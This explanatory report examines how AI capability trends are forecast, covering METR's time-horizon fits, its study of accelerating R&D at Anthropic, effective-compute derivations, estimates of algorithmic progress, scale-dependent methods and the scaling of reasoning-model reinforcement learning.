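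A slope also depends on the first date in the fit. METR's January 2026 table gives doubling times of 196, 131 and 89 days for fits that start in 2019, 2023 and 2024. (For GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, the longest fit uses values from the old suite.) Starting from Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes and extending each trend by two years gives:

| Start of the fit | Doubling time | Growth in two years | Horizon after two years |
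|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 13 times | about 70 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 48 times | about 255 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 300 times | about 1,600 hours |

In 40-hour working weeks, the three forecasts are a little under two weeks, a little over six, and forty. All three rows use METR's data and the same starting value. Doubling times that differ by a factor of about two produce forecasts that differ by a factor of 23, because the difference compounds with every doubling.

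Fitting the trend over a longer window uses more data points but assumes a constant pace. A shorter window follows recent changes better but leaves fewer models to average out the noise. The published uncertainty covers only part of the uncertainty from this choice. For the fit since 2023, METR gives a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time, or growth of 23 to 113 times in two years. The fits since 2019 and since 2024 both give results outside that range.

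Anthropic had the same problem in April 2026 when it measured a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, on its own version of the ECI. When the company let the trend line's slope change at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. When it moved the change to Claude Opus 4.6, the slope rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28. Only two months separated Opus 4.6 from Mythos Preview, so the larger figure mostly reflects the short time between two good models.

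One way to choose a trend line is to hide the newest models and see which line predicts them best. Epoch tested eight curve shapes this way in its April report, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, and judged them mainly on forecasts up to six months ahead. Several accelerating curves did about equally well on any given measure, so Epoch could not settle on a precise growth rate.

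### Inside one company

The trend lines so far exclude companies' unreleased models. On 5 November 2026, METR published a study that included some of these models, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its staff had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team was equivalent to two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR's list of the data, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes scores for internal models, training compute, gains in algorithmic efficiency and staff surveys.

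METR relied heavily on AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. AECI values are not directly comparable with Epoch's ECI values, because Anthropic uses its own set of evaluations, which can change between launches. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.8 used 11 evaluations, while earlier launches used 25, according to an Anthropic note quoted in *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* by the blogger abstatisticalconsulting.

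On this index, METR estimates that Anthropic's scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

The estimate depends on the analysis, and Bot Mutiny reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative choices. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR says this figure may differ from the main estimate because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the early scores were too low, the jump to the recent scores would exaggerate the acceleration. METR also warns that the pace before October 2025 may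 have been unusually slow, which would make the ratio larger.

METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had reported in the documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR says this is because it included newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training runs ended between July and October 2026. Mowshowitz argues that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos with no other change of pace, and that the internal models rule this out. Scores kept climbing after the jump, which certainly weakens that reading, but this evidence comes from only three models.

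Unreleased models also have no release date, so an analyst has to plot them by the end of training or some other internal date. If the analyst plots older models by release date, the newest points sit too far to the left by comparison, and the trend line is too steep. Correcting this requires dating every model the same way, which only someone with access to the company's records can do.

Outsiders can't repeat most of METR's analysis. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR states that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check,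 but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That reason is plausible, but the secrecy leaves the public relying on METR's judgement. METR's access was still useful. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR compared a risk report that Anthropic had published in August with non-public data and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration.

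METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but calls that figure substantially uncertain. If the pace has doubled and the 80% is right, the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025. It gave little weight to informal polls in which Anthropic's staff said the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. As Infobae explains, people answered with little thought, and a faster individual doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

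METR is more confident about compute. It examined Anthropic's figures and concluded that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Compute may well have kept growing, and growth at the old rate would still have contributed to the scores, but it can't easily explain why they began to rise faster. If METR is right, most of the change must have come from the recipe or from the way the index measures the newest models. A forecaster in October 2025 who knew exactly how much compute Anthropic would use over the next year, and extended the company's line at its old slope, would still have fallen short by about eleven months of progress at the old pace.

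## How growing inputs turn a scaling curve into a trend over time

To turn a scaling curve into a trend over time, we need to know how fast developers increase training compute and improve their methods. If compute and the efficiency of those methods both grow by a steady percentage each year, the reducible loss shrinks by a steady percentage each year too.

### The derivation

For a single recipe with the best split between parameters and data, the reducible loss $R$ follows a power law in compute, $R = kC^{-s}$. Now suppose a developer finds a method that reaches any given loss with a third of the compute. A run of $C$ operations then does as well as a run of $3C$ under the old recipe. Writing $M$ for this multiplier gives

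$$R = k\,(MC)^{-s}$$

The product $MC$ is the *effective compute*, meaning training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since a reference recipe. Let both factors grow exponentially, with $t$ in years:

$$C = C_0\,e^{g_C t}, \qquad M = e^{g_M t}$$

Each $g$ is the natural logarithm of a yearly growth factor, so compute that grows fivefold a year has $g_C = \ln 5 \approx 1.61$. Putting both into the power law gives

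$$R(t) = R_0\,e^{-s(g_C + g_M)\,t}$$

where $R_0$ is the reducible loss at the start. Plotted against the calendar, the logarithm of the reducible loss falls in a straight line with slope $-s(g_C + g_M)$, whereas the scaling curve has slope $-s$ on its log-log axes.

### A worked example

Hoffmann and colleagues' Chinchilla results imply a compute exponent of $s \approx 0.154$. If compute grows 5-fold a year and method efficiency grows 3-fold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. Since $15^{-0.154} \approx 0.66$, the frontier's reducible loss then falls by 34% a year. With the same growth in compute and no new methods, it would fall by 22%.

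| Year | Compute | Method efficiency | Effective compute | Reducible loss at the frontier | Reducible loss with the original recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 15 | 66% | 78% |
| 2 | 25 | 9 | 225 | 43% | 61% |
| 3 | 125 | 27 | 3,375 | 29% | 48% |

These percentages apply only to the reducible loss, the part above the floor. For a model like Chinchilla, a 34% cut in reducible loss lowers total loss by less than 3%.

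Now suppose an analyst plots the frontier models from this example against their training compute, on log-log axes. The points form a perfectly straight line, with an apparent exponent of

$$s\,\frac{g_C + g_M}{g_C} = 0.154 \times \frac{2.71}{1.61} \approx 0.26$$

No recipe in the example improves as quickly with compute as the chart shows, even though the chart looks exactly like a scaling curve. A developer who read it as one would expect ten times the compute to remove 45% of the reducible loss, and about 15 times to halve it. With the current recipe, ten times the compute would remove only 30%, and halving the loss would take about 90 times.

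The apparent exponent holds only while compute and methods keep growing at the same relative rates. Suppose growth in compute drops from 5 times a year to 2:

| Compute growth per year | Method gain per year | Fall in reducible loss per year | Time to halve it | Apparent exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 3 times | 34% | 20 months | 0.26 |
| 2 times | 3 times (keeps its pace) | 24% | 30 months | 0.40 |
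| 2 times | 1.6 times (slows in proportion) | 16% | 46 months | 0.26 |

In the middle row, progress over time has slowed, but the curve against compute is steeper because methods improve more for each extra unit of compute. Someone looking only at that curve could conclude that scaling had started to work better. The last row has the old apparent exponent and the slowest progress. After five years, 25% of the starting reducible loss would remain in the middle row and 41% in the last, so a forecast of the effects of slower compute growth depends heavily on how the rate of improvement in methods responds.

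### What the formula assumes

The derivation treats $s$ as a constant, but estimates of it vary with the data, the tokenizer and the fitting method. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* measured an exponent of 0.093 for its own small Transformers. With that value and the same growth rates, the frontier's reducible loss would fall by 22% a year instead of 34%. With an exponent of 0.178, from Besiroglu and colleagues' refit of the Chinchilla data, it would fall by 38%.

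The formula also assumes that gains multiply. A method that saves a factor of two should do so at any scale, and two such methods should together save a factor of four.

Finally, it assumes one continuing kind of training, measured on one kind of loss. METR's finding that Anthropic's models began to improve about twice as fast, without faster growth in training compute, suggests that this assumption can easily fail. In the example, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. If a capability score rises with the logarithm of effective compute, doubling its pace would require 225-fold annual growth. With training compute still growing 5-fold a year, methods would have to improve 45-fold a year. A new kind of training, or some peculiarity of the index, is easier to believe than an improvement that large from pretraining alone.

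### How fast compute has grown

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the same figure of 5 times a year for the models trained with the most compute. If that rate continued until 2030, the largest models would use about 3,000 times as much compute as today's.

The growth rate depends on which models an analyst counts. Epoch AI found growth of 4.1 times a year for notable models between 2010 and May 2024, and 5.3 times a year for models that were among the ten largest at release. Growth in that second group seems to have slowed to about 4.2 times a year around 2018. For the largest language models, growth after mid-2020 was 5.0 times a year, with a 90% interval of 3.1 to 7.3. If methods still improve threefold a year, the annual fall in the worked example ranges from 29% to 38% across that interval.

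Epoch also checked its growth rates against individual models. GPT-3, released in May 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. If training compute had grown 4 times a year from then, it would have reached 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. At 5 times a year, it would have reached 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is between the two projections.

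Developers can increase training compute by buying more chips, using better ones or running them for longer. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post from February 2026, cites an Epoch estimate that the number of operations a dollar buys has grown by 30% a year. At that rate, if compute per run grows fivefold a year, spending per run must grow about 3.8-fold. On a logarithmic scale, cheaper computation accounts for about 16% of the growth in compute and higher spending for about 84%.

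That extra spending pays for both larger clusters and longer runs, but a developer can't keep lengthening runs forever. Meta's largest Llama 3 model took the equivalent of 80 days to train. Doubling that three times would give a run of 640 days, and its methods would be nearly two years old by the time it finished.

If spending per run stopped rising, compute would grow by a factor of only 1.3 a year. The reducible loss in the example would then fall by 19% a year if methods kept improving at the same rate, and by about 7% if their improvement slowed in proportion to compute growth.

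It is easy to count the same gain as both compute and method. In the post's hypothetical example, Anthropic's chips spend 60% of their capacity on useful operations. The company buys more chips, congestion between them cuts this to 40%, and engineers work out how to restore it to 60%. This 1.5-fold gain raises the number of operations in the finished run, so $C$ already includes it and $M$ shouldn't, even though the company might call it an improvement in methods.

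### Why past models separate compute and methods poorly

An analyst who has only the frontier models from the worked example can measure that reducible loss falls by 34% a year while compute grows 5 times. She cannot measure $s$ and $g_M$ separately, because many pairs of values give the same line:

| Exponent $s$ | Method gain per year | Reducible loss removed by 10 times the compute, same recipe |
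|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 13 times | 21% |
| 0.154 | 3 times | 30% |
| 0.20 | 1.6 times | 37% |
| 0.26 | none | 45% |

All four pairs fit the frontier's history perfectly, but they imply very different things about what developers could achieve with or without more compute. Scatter around the trend in real data helps a little to distinguish the pairs, but compute and methods have both improved over time, so their effects are hard to separate statistically.

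Models that are off the trend are more informative. Training a small model today tests new methods at an old scale. Tests of old methods with today's compute are rarer because few developers want to spend so much on an outdated model.

Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, a recent small model, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs about $73 to train, whereas GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* offers a possible breakdown of this 600-fold saving: a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from running the hardware more efficiently and 8 from better data. If only the algorithms and the data count towards $M$, methods improved 40-fold in seven years, or 1.7-fold a year. The post's author claims no expertise and presents the breakdown as a plausibility check, so the individual factors are guesses.

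### Estimating progress from published models

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses published results for language models from 2012 to 2023. About 231 of these had all the information the analysis needed: publication date, parameter count, training data size, and loss on passages from Wikipedia or the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of annotated text. The main analysis included at most three models from any one paper so that a few papers would not dominate.

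It then added the date to the Chinchilla formula. With $Y$ for the year of publication and $Y_0$ for a reference year, the version without a floor is

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}\,e^{-a(Y-Y_0)} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\,e^{-b(Y-Y_0)}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the yearly rates at which better methods shrink the two penalties. A later model can therefore reach the same loss with fewer parameters or less data. Parameter efficiency grows at a rate of $a/\alpha$, and data efficiency at $b/\beta$. Training compute is proportional to the product of parameters and data, so these two rates add up to $g_M$. The team left out the floor because they could not estimate it well from their data, and they report that including it made little difference to the rate of progress.

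The compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This equals a gain of 2.7 times a year (1.8 to 6.3), the usual basis for the threefold figure in the worked example. The team compared about 90 versions of the formula by their accuracy on models left out of the fit. Pooling the ten best widened the interval to between 1.5 and 17.6 months, equal to a gain of between 1.6 and 256 times a year.

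Applying the central estimate to the whole period from 2014 to 2023 gives a gain of about 22,000 times from better methods. Training compute grew about a millionfold over the same period, so effective compute grew about 22 billion times. Ho and colleagues also compared pairs of models and calculated how much each factor contributed to the drop in loss, averaging over the possible orders of adding the factors. More compute accounted for 60–95% of the improvement and better methods for the rest.

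No pair of models in the team's data directly shows a gain as large as the total of 22,000, and the team warned that some methods might help only at large scale. It also tried formulas in which the exponents changed over time, and these predicted the held-out models nearly as well. The data therefore don't show whether better methods moved the scaling curve down or made it steeper, which would have very different consequences if compute stopped growing. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites Whitfill (2025), who argues that correcting for the link between compute and measured efficiency could shrink the estimated gain by about a factor of ten.

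One way round the problem is to measure the effect of compute separately, on models that share a recipe. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* does this with a capability score instead of loss. It relates a model's score $S$ to its training compute $F$ by

$$S = k \ln F + b$$

where $k$ is the value of extra compute and $b$ is the quality of the methods. The team estimated $k$ within three generations of Meta's Llama models, treating each generation as one recipe. With $k$ fixed, it calculated $b$ for every other model and tracked how fast $b$ rose at the frontier.

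On average, $k$ was 0.168 and $b$ rose by 0.297 a year, so matching a year's improvement in methods would take about 6 times as much compute ($e^{0.297/0.168}$). The paper also finds that the frontier score rose by about 0.55 a year in total. Subtracting 0.297 leaves about 0.25 for compute, which at this $k$ means that compute grew by a factor of about 4.5 a year. This agrees well with Epoch's direct estimates.

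But the result is very sensitive to $k$, which is in the denominator of an exponent. The Llama 2 models give $k = 0.20$ and a gain of 4 times a year, while the Llama 3.1 models give $k = 0.12$ and a gain of 20 times a year. With statistical uncertainty included, the paper's range is 1 to 50 times a year. The team is suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no good reason to exclude it. Each value of $k$ also depends on how Meta divided compute between parameters and data.

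For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) instead trained old and new recipes themselves. They took one public model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained combinations of them, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run. They compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss on one collection isn't a fair way to compare models trained on different ones. Over the period, newer data reduced the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 12.0, and newer model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

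Multiplying those savings gives a factor of 44. But when Patel and Han compared the oldest recipe and data directly with the newest, they found an improvement of only 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. So the savings did not multiply, even though the effects of data and design on benchmark scores roughly added up. Data quality may also matter less in larger models. Patel and Han point out that a small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, while a large one may gain from more text of any quality.

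Their yearly gain is close to the 1.7 times from nanochat and well below the estimates from published models. Easy benchmarks and the choice of recipes could explain part of the difference, and scale could explain more. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that earlier estimates mostly left out both better data and methods that work better with more compute, and that relaxing those estimates' assumptions could change some of them by nearly a factor of ten.

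### Methods that save more at larger scales

Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT looked for the missing gains experimentally in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, first released in November 2025. They replaced parts of a small modern Transformer with older versions and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer parts reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The baseline was an LSTM, which reads text one token at a time and carries a summary forward. LSTMs were the main type of language model before Transformers. Together, all the improvements since the LSTM reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, compared with 21.7 if the individual savings had multiplied.

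The team added rough estimates from other papers for better data, better tokenizers and *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. That brought the total to about 76 times, which is 290 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' 22,000.

The team trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes to see whether scale could fill the gap. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformers to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. The Transformer's curve was steeper, so its advantage grew as both kinds of model improved.

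The effect on $M$ follows from the two curves. Let the old recipe have reducible loss $k_1C^{-s_1}$ and the new one $k_2C^{-s_2}$, with $s_2$ larger than $s_1$. To match the new recipe at compute $C$, the old recipe needs an amount of compute proportional to $C^{s_2/s_1}$. Dividing by $C$ gives the multiplier

$$M(C) \propto C^{\,s_2/s_1 - 1}$$

$M$ is constant if the old and new curves have equal exponents, but if the new curve is steeper, $M$ rises whenever compute rises, even if nobody has had a new idea since the switch.

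Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for 2023. At that scale, moving from LSTMs to Transformers reduced the compute needed by an estimated factor of 352. Replacing Kaplan's division of compute between parameters and data with Chinchilla's reduced it by another factor of 3.7, and this saving also grows with scale because Kaplan's advice becomes worse for larger runs. Improvements that worked equally well at every scale added only a factor of 2.6. The combined reduction is a factor of about 3,360, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. This total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000.

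The experiments support the idea, but the figure of 352 depends on a very long extrapolation. At 20 tokens per parameter, training the team's largest Transformer takes about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the extrapolation covers a factor of roughly 100,000 in compute. Small errors in either slope would change the figure substantially over that range. When the team varied the difference in slopes by 25% in either direction, the two changes still accounted for most of the logarithmic gain. The team also admits that better settings might have improved the LSTMs, which few researchers have tried to scale.

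The yearly rate of a scale-dependent efficiency gain depends on which model we compare against. In one example, a developer trains a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each larger than the last. The series becomes 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs as compute grows. It is always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so its yearly improvement relative to them is zero.

Mixing the two comparisons leads to double counting. Suppose an old recipe has an illustrative exponent of 0.10 and its replacement has 0.154. If developers scale up the new recipe fivefold a year and change nothing else, the reducible loss falls by 22% a year. Measured against the old recipe, $M$ grows about 2.4 times a year. An analyst who multiplies that growth by the fivefold scale-up and then applies the new exponent will predict a fall of 32%, which counts the steeper slope twice.

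The worked example carries this risk. Its exponent comes from Transformers, but its threefold gain is rounded from an estimate made by fitting one set of exponents to older models and Transformers together. If most of that gain came from the move to Transformers, the true annual fall would be much closer to 22% than to 34%. If compute growth dropped to 2 times a year with no further improvement in methods, the annual fall would be only 10%.

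*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) says that Gundlach's team has conclusively shown the multiplicative formula to be wrong. "Conclusively" seems too strong for an extrapolation from such small models, though the measured difference in slopes is hard to reconcile with the formula. To illustrate the problem, the paper describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough compute to exploit them. If compute stopped growing in that case, capability would eventually stop growing too, however many new algorithms researchers found.

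The same paper also gives a reason why a real slowdown might be milder. Developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected their runs to keep growing. With a fixed amount of compute, they might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as many university researchers already do. The share of past gains that depended on scale would then overstate how much a compute shortage would slow progress. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the importance of these methods as only weak evidence against using past progress to predict the future.

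### Davidson's reply

The issue matters for forecasts of a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems improve AI software so quickly that progress keeps accelerating without much more hardware. Some forecasters estimate its likelihood by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. If growing compute has inflated the measured efficiency gains, this ratio is too high for a world where compute stays nearly constant.

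Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this argument but thinks the correction is probably small. It depends on how companies measure their progress. He imagines a company that trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and, using better algorithms, trains a new one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. All his numbers are invented for illustration. The company could calculate the year's gain at the new scale or at the old one:

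| | At the 2026 scale | At the 2025 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used with the 2026 algorithms | 3 × 10²⁵ | 1 × 10²⁵ |
| Compute the 2025 algorithms would need to match the result | 1 × 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Efficiency gain | about 3.3 times | 2.5 times |

Davidson guesses that companies use the calculation on the left, because they have already trained the new model at full size. The calculation on the right is a better guide to a world with constant compute, because it excludes gains from the extra compute a method received after its discovery. In his example, the choice changes the measured gain only from 3.3 to 2.5.

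The difference is small because only a year separates the two recipes. Suppose the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by 63% a year as compute grows. A company that compares each recipe with the one from the year before credits the switch to the Transformer with at most one year of that growth, a factor of 1.63. The extra credit stops the next year, when both recipes in the comparison are Transformers. For a historian who keeps comparing new models with an LSTM, the extra factor keeps compounding and reaches more than 200 after eleven years.

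This is a good answer to anyone who applies the 88% from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* directly to a company's recent measurements. The objection still applies to long historical estimates such as the 22,000-fold gain, and a company can still overstate each year's gain if it keeps introducing methods that work better at scale. Davidson's invented numbers illustrate what a modest dependence on scale would do in the worked example. In his table, three times the compute raises the gain by a factor of 1.33, which corresponds to $M$ growing with compute to the power 0.26. With that dependence, if compute growth slowed from a factor of 5 a year to a factor of 2, methods would improve by a factor of about 2.4 a year and reducible loss would fall by 21%. This is between the 24% for methods that keep their pace and the 16% for methods that slow in proportion.

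Real measurements of this kind would be valuable. Karthik Tadepalli ran simulations for GovAI's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), and a software intelligence explosion occurred in 49% of them. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress explained 45% of the uncertainty in the outcome. Tadepalli relies mainly on the compute needed to run models, which can fall at a different rate from the compute needed to train them. Davidson wants AI companies to publish the data for his calculations.

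## Reasoning training as a change of recipe

The derivation above assumes that every model on the frontier comes from the same kind of training. That stopped being true in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, the first model to make large benchmark gains through *reasoning training*. In reasoning training, the developer gives a pretrained model problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and coding, and lets it write a long chain of thought before each answer. This is a form of *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which a model learns from scores for its own attempts rather than by imitating text.

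*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) describes a typical setup. At each step, the model makes 16 attempts at each of 48 maths problems. A correct answer scores +1 and a wrong one −1, and the training program subtracts the problem's average score from each attempt's score. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average is −0.5, so each right attempt counts as +1.5 and each wrong one as −0.5. The program then makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 attempts are right or all are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Developers therefore need a steady supply of problems near the limit of the model's ability.

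A pretraining curve can't be used to forecast the gains from reasoning training, because it relates the number of parameters and the amount of training text to next-token loss, which chain-of-thought reasoning hardly changes. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the base model of DeepSeek-V3. In Epoch AI's September 2026 table, V3 scores 133.1 on the ECI and R1 scores 139.7. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* cites an estimate that R1's RL cost about 20% as much as pretraining. Khatri and colleagues put the figure at only 3.75% for R1-Zero, a sister model.

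Either figure is small for a gain of 6.6 points. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scores 3.5 points more than Llama 3.1 70B and used roughly 5.8 times the compute, if both were trained on the same amount of text. At that rate, 20% more compute would add less than half a point. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* likewise attributes o1's lead over GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, to a new method rather than to much more training compute.

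A frontier trend line stays straight across such a change. In an invented example, a new training method arrives every year and adds 8 points in its first year, 4 in its second, 2 in its third and nothing after that. From the third year on, the frontier gains 14 points a year, so the line is straight even though the gains from every existing method are shrinking. If no new method arrives one year, the frontier gains only 6 points, and if none arrives the next year either, it gains 2. No one could have predicted this slowdown from the line's earlier shape.

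### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri's team used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200 processors, about a quarter of them on a single run. Most experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics. The team regularly tested each model on 1,000 held-out problems and fitted an S-shaped curve to the pass rate $R$:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

$C$ is the compute spent on RL, in GPU-hours, and $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start. $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed for half the total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. The team also tried the power law that researchers use for pretraining. When they fitted it to the first half of the largest run, it predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem, but the pass rate levelled off near 0.65.

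For that run, the S-shaped fit gave $A = 0.645$, $B = 1.70$ and $C_{\text{mid}}$ of about 10,900 GPU-hours. Putting these values into the formula shows how soon the returns shrink:

| GPU-hours of RL | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|
| 10,900 | 50% |
| 25,000 | 80% |
| 50,000 | 93% |
| 100,000 | 98% |
| 200,000 (extrapolated) | 99% |

Near the ceiling, each doubling of compute closes about 70% of the remaining gap, whereas in pretraining a doubling removes only 10–12% of the reducible loss. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because one is based on pass rates and the other on losses, but this RL curve clearly levels off within a much smaller range of compute.

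Some design choices raised the ceiling:

| Change | Fitted ceiling before | Fitted ceiling after |
|---|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Room for longer answers (14,000 to 32,000 tokens) | 0.610 | 0.645 |
| Larger batches (768 to 2,048) | 0.610 | 0.645 |
| A larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 0.610 | 0.710 |

Replacing DAPO, a popular training objective, with either of two newer ones also raised the ceiling by a wide margin. Other choices mainly affected how quickly a run approached its ceiling. These included how to average the objective over attempts, how to rescale the rewards and which problems to drop once they became easy.

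The division between changes that affect efficiency and changes that affect the ceiling isn't clean. Khatri and colleagues say in their abstract that the method for coordinating the chips that generate attempts with the chips that update the model mostly changes efficiency, but in an appendix they say that it moves the ceiling too. They also combined their best choices into one recipe, ScaleRL, and then undid them one at a time. Every version ended within about 0.02 of the same ceiling, even the one without the more precise arithmetic. That fix had helped so much earlier because the older objective was sensitive to small numerical errors. So the effect of a single change on the ceiling depends on the rest of the recipe.

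Short trials can also make the worse recipe look better. When allowed longer answers, the model needed more than four times as much compute to reach half its gain, but it finished higher. Some recipes never reach their ceiling. A version of DeepSeek's method became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as more and more answers ran past the length limit.

### How far ahead the curve can predict

The team fitted its curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the largest run and extended it to 100,000, and the pass rate followed the prediction closely. This is limited evidence, because by the formula the model had already made 93% of its gain, so the second half of the run could add at most 0.03 to the pass rate, whatever the starting value. Three repeated runs gave a margin of error of 0.02 for the ceiling. A forecast of no further improvement would have been nearly as accurate. The run with Llama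 4 Scout was a somewhat harder test, because the team fitted the first 16,000 GPU-hours and predicted up to 45,000, and under the formula the pass rate could rise by just under 0.06 over that stretch.

In both cases the team predicted the end of a run from its beginning, whereas OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 came from separate, smaller models. Interconnects' *How to scale RL* also describes this difference from pretraining laws. Khatri's smaller runs helped the team choose a recipe, but they didn't predict the largest run's result. Extending the run with batches of 768 would have given a ceiling of 0.610 instead of 0.645.

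Later tests have given mixed results. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems and another on maths and coding. They fitted Khatri's S-curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The two formulas fitted the first 200 steps almost equally well. After that, the maths-only model stayed closer to the straight line, while the other flattened as the S-curve predicted. Forecasts were reliable on maths benchmarks but much less so on coding and planning.

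The two formulas are hard to tell apart because the middle of an S-curve is almost straight. Going from a quarter to three quarters of the gain takes $9^{1/B}$ times as much compute, which is only 3.6 times as much for Khatri's largest run. A developer who sees steady gains over that range can't tell how close the ceiling is. Meta reported in April 2026 that its Muse Spark model's success on the training problems rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of RL steps. This is evidence that RL can run smoothly on a commercial model, but it gives little indication of where the gains will end.

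*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) also finds that most runs are too short to reveal a ceiling. Its more useful finding for forecasting is that a model's pretraining loss predicts its performance after a lot of RL better than it predicts performance just before RL. In the smallest models, with 20 million parameters, pretraining loss also predicted the fitted ceiling. A developer with a better base model can therefore start a new and higher RL curve, even after the old one has flattened. RL still has no accepted equivalent of the Chinchilla formula. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) fits small runs to predict large ones, but it still calls the basic scaling behaviour of RL "poorly understood".

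### When RL catches up with the budget

Early reasoning models could improve quickly partly because RL initially used so little compute. Suppose a company's RL compute starts at 1% of its pretraining compute and grows tenfold with each generation of models, while pretraining compute stays the same. The first increase raises total compute by 9%. The second raises it by 82% and makes RL compute equal to pretraining compute. A third would multiply the total by 5.5. After the second increase, RL compute can keep growing only about as fast as the whole compute budget.

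The budget grows in the meantime, which delays this a little. If RL starts at a share $s$ of the budget and grows by a factor $g$ per generation, while the budget grows by a factor $b$, the number of generations before RL fills the budget is

$$n = \frac{\ln(1/s)}{\ln(g/b)}$$

OpenAI released o3 four months after o1 and indicated that o3 had used ten times as much training compute, which Epoch AI takes to mean compute for reasoning training. If $g = 10$, generations last four months and the budget grows fourfold a year, then $b$ is about 1.6. RL compute that starts at 1% of the budget fills it in two and a half generations, or ten months. Its growth then drops from a thousandfold a year to fourfold. If performance rises with the logarithm of RL compute, the yearly gain from that compute falls to a fifth of what it was.

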